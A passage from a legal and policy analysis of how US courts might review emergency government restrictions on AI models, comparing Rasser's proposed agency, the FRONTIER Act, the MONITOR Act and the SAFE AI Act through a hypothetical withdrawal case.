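Under hard look review, the regulator's answer to the court would depend on why it is unsure how often the model answers dangerous requests. If it had run too few tests, it could send the model 1,000 more of these requests. If the model answered five of them, the plausible range for the rate would shrink to about 0.2% to 1.2%. A judge could fairly ask why the regulator had not run these tests, since they would take only an afternoon. But if the regulator was unsure because it did not know how real criminals phrase their requests, more tests of the same kind would not help, and it could explain this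 to the court and act without them.

A court applying proportionality can no longer decide the case just by comparing numbers. The company would point to the lower end of the range, where withdrawal stops two answers at a cost of $20 million, and the regulator would point to the upper end, where it stops 210. The result would depend on which side loses when the evidence is uncertain. EU judges would probably let the regulator act, as they did over antibiotics in animal feed, if it had assessed the evidence as thoroughly as it could.

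Scrutiny that rises over time suits this version of the case best. The regulator could withdraw the model for three days while testing it. If the rate were near 0.05%, verified access would let through about two answers in the remaining 18 days, and the regulator would struggle to justify keeping the model off sale. If the rate were near 5%, it would let through about 180, and the regulator would have a strong case for the full withdrawal.

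### Proposals for an emergency power

The June restriction on Anthropic's models prompted several proposals for a more orderly process. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published on the national security site War on the Rocks, Martijn Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with US technology policy, asks Congress to create an independent agency to review the security of AI models, along with a narrow emergency power. Use of that power would require written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review. The government would have to prove its case, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

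Rasser proposes measures that get stricter as the risk grows. A narrow way around a model's safeguards might require a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in misuse might require narrower access and more logging. For a high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass, the agency would impose temporary restrictions and controlled access. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Under this proposal, our regulator would probably have to start with verified access, unless it could show that the answers posed an acute threat.

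In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the reported flaw and could then order a temporary remedy. Rasser thinks this is feasible because the agency would be checking one claim against tests it had run before the model's release. It would then have 30 days to write its full determination. In our case the company would finish its fix after 21 days, so the order could end before the agency had explained it. A short statement of reasons on the first day would prevent that.

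Rasser also doesn't specify how strictly judges should review the result. "Proportionality" could require the agency to choose a measure in proportion to the danger, or it could be a test that judges apply for themselves. These two readings would lead to very different lawsuits.

The case for deferring to such an agency would also depend on its staff. Rasser would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. The center has run more than 40 evaluations, but it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

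Londoño opposes government vetting of AI models but wants Congress to pass a law that limits restrictions to significant risks, requires public reasons for them and allows appeals. Rasser and Londoño largely agree about what a regulator should have to put in writing, though they disagree about how large it should be.

Published criteria would probably help a court more than a change in the standard of review. A company can't show that officials departed from criteria it has never seen. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that the June order had no published criteria. If the Commerce Department had published a threshold beforehand, a judge could have checked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against it without understanding how they work. The administration has since set up a framework for reviewing new models but hadn't released it by mid-October, according to *The Many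 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but none had become law by early December 2026. The July version of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers courts in the most detail. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The provisions described here are from the July text.

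The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Our regulator would therefore have to connect the five daily answers to an attack on that scale, not just to ordinary theft.

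The Secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding stating its factual basis and main reasons, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. The bill would forbid a second provisional order against similar activity unless the facts were materially different.

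The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have ten days after receiving the order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary would choose the officer who ran the hearing.

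Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless the challenge claimed that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. Only the federal district court in Washington could then hear the case. It would have to set a timetable within ten days, and the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or capricious, or otherwise unlawful. The bill does not choose between minimal review and a hard look, since supporters of both say they are interpreting "arbitrary or capricious".

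If the Secretary withdrew our model by provisional order, the order could run until day 45, although the fix would be ready on day 21. If the company asked for a hearing on the first day, it might not get a result until day 31. It could also ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. That would be the only review certain to finish before the fix was ready, and the official who issued the order would conduct it.

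If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse, no court could review it, except under the constitutional exception. The 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models would have been unreviewable in the same way. Congress could fix this by letting the district court review any provisional order that has lasted more than, say, ten days, and overturn it only for a serious error.

The constitutional exception might not help a company that officials had punished for criticising them. Such a company would be objecting to the motive behind one order, but the exception covers claims against the law and the Secretary's authority. Judges usually read limits on constitutional claims narrowly, so they might still hear the case.

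Even a final order would be hard to suspend. The July bill would let the court suspend one only if it determined that the order actually was arbitrary or unlawful, so showing that the company was likely to win would not be enough. Read literally, the bill would make a temporary suspension as hard to get as a final victory.

The bill allows partial restrictions, for example on particular groups of users, but doesn't expressly require the Secretary to prefer them or to use the mildest measure. But the Secretary would have to lift an order to the extent that the suspended activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Our company could argue that access for verified users presents no such risk, so the Secretary must at least allow that. If judges accepted this reading, the company would in effect have a less intrusive measure test, but only for catastrophic risks.

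The clause that makes this procedure exclusive would have the greatest effect on cases like Anthropic's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that no federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The clause also covers the President, and a company could sue over a restriction that violated it. The Commerce Department could no longer use the export statute, with its exemption from ordinary review, for that purpose. But officials might avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign army would use the model. A court would then have to decide what their real reason was.

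Courts would have less reason to defer to the Secretary than to an expert agency. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would have to consult but could overrule. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the scheme. If the Secretary withdrew a model against the Under Secretary's advice, a judge would have little reason to treat the decision as an expert one. The court could borrow the rule from the EU antibiotics case and require the Secretary to give scientific reasons for rejecting the advice.

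### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Licensing would change the lawsuit even if the standard of review stayed the same, because a model would stay off sale until the government approved it, whereas under an emergency order it is on sale until the government acts. The regulator could block a release just by being slow, and a company would have to persuade a court that the delay was unreasonable.

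A company that already had its licence would have some protection. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or withdrawing the licence, unless the violation is wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Our regulator would probably rely on the safety exception, and the court would have to decide whether five answers a day justified skipping the notice. If the court decided they did, *Glover* would leave the regulator wide freedom to choose between suspending the licence and limiting it.

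The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Their announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but doesn't explain how courts would review that authority. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

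That timetable would make early orders harder to review. The government would eventually set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies, so a judge could compare an order with the standards and the government's test results. But during the first 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model before those standards existed. Congress could require the Secretary to state in each early order the level of danger that justified it, and to explain any later departure from that level.

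The SAFE draft would also let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit would be much harder to review than the withdrawal of our model. Testers can count our model's dangerous answers, but the limit would address harm from models that nobody has built yet. Under minimal review or special deference, courts would uphold almost any limit. A judge taking a hard look could ask why the agency hadn't chosen a rate twice as high, and the agency might have no good answer. It would be easier for both sides if the agency had to state, when it set the limit, which test results would lead it to raise or lower the limit.
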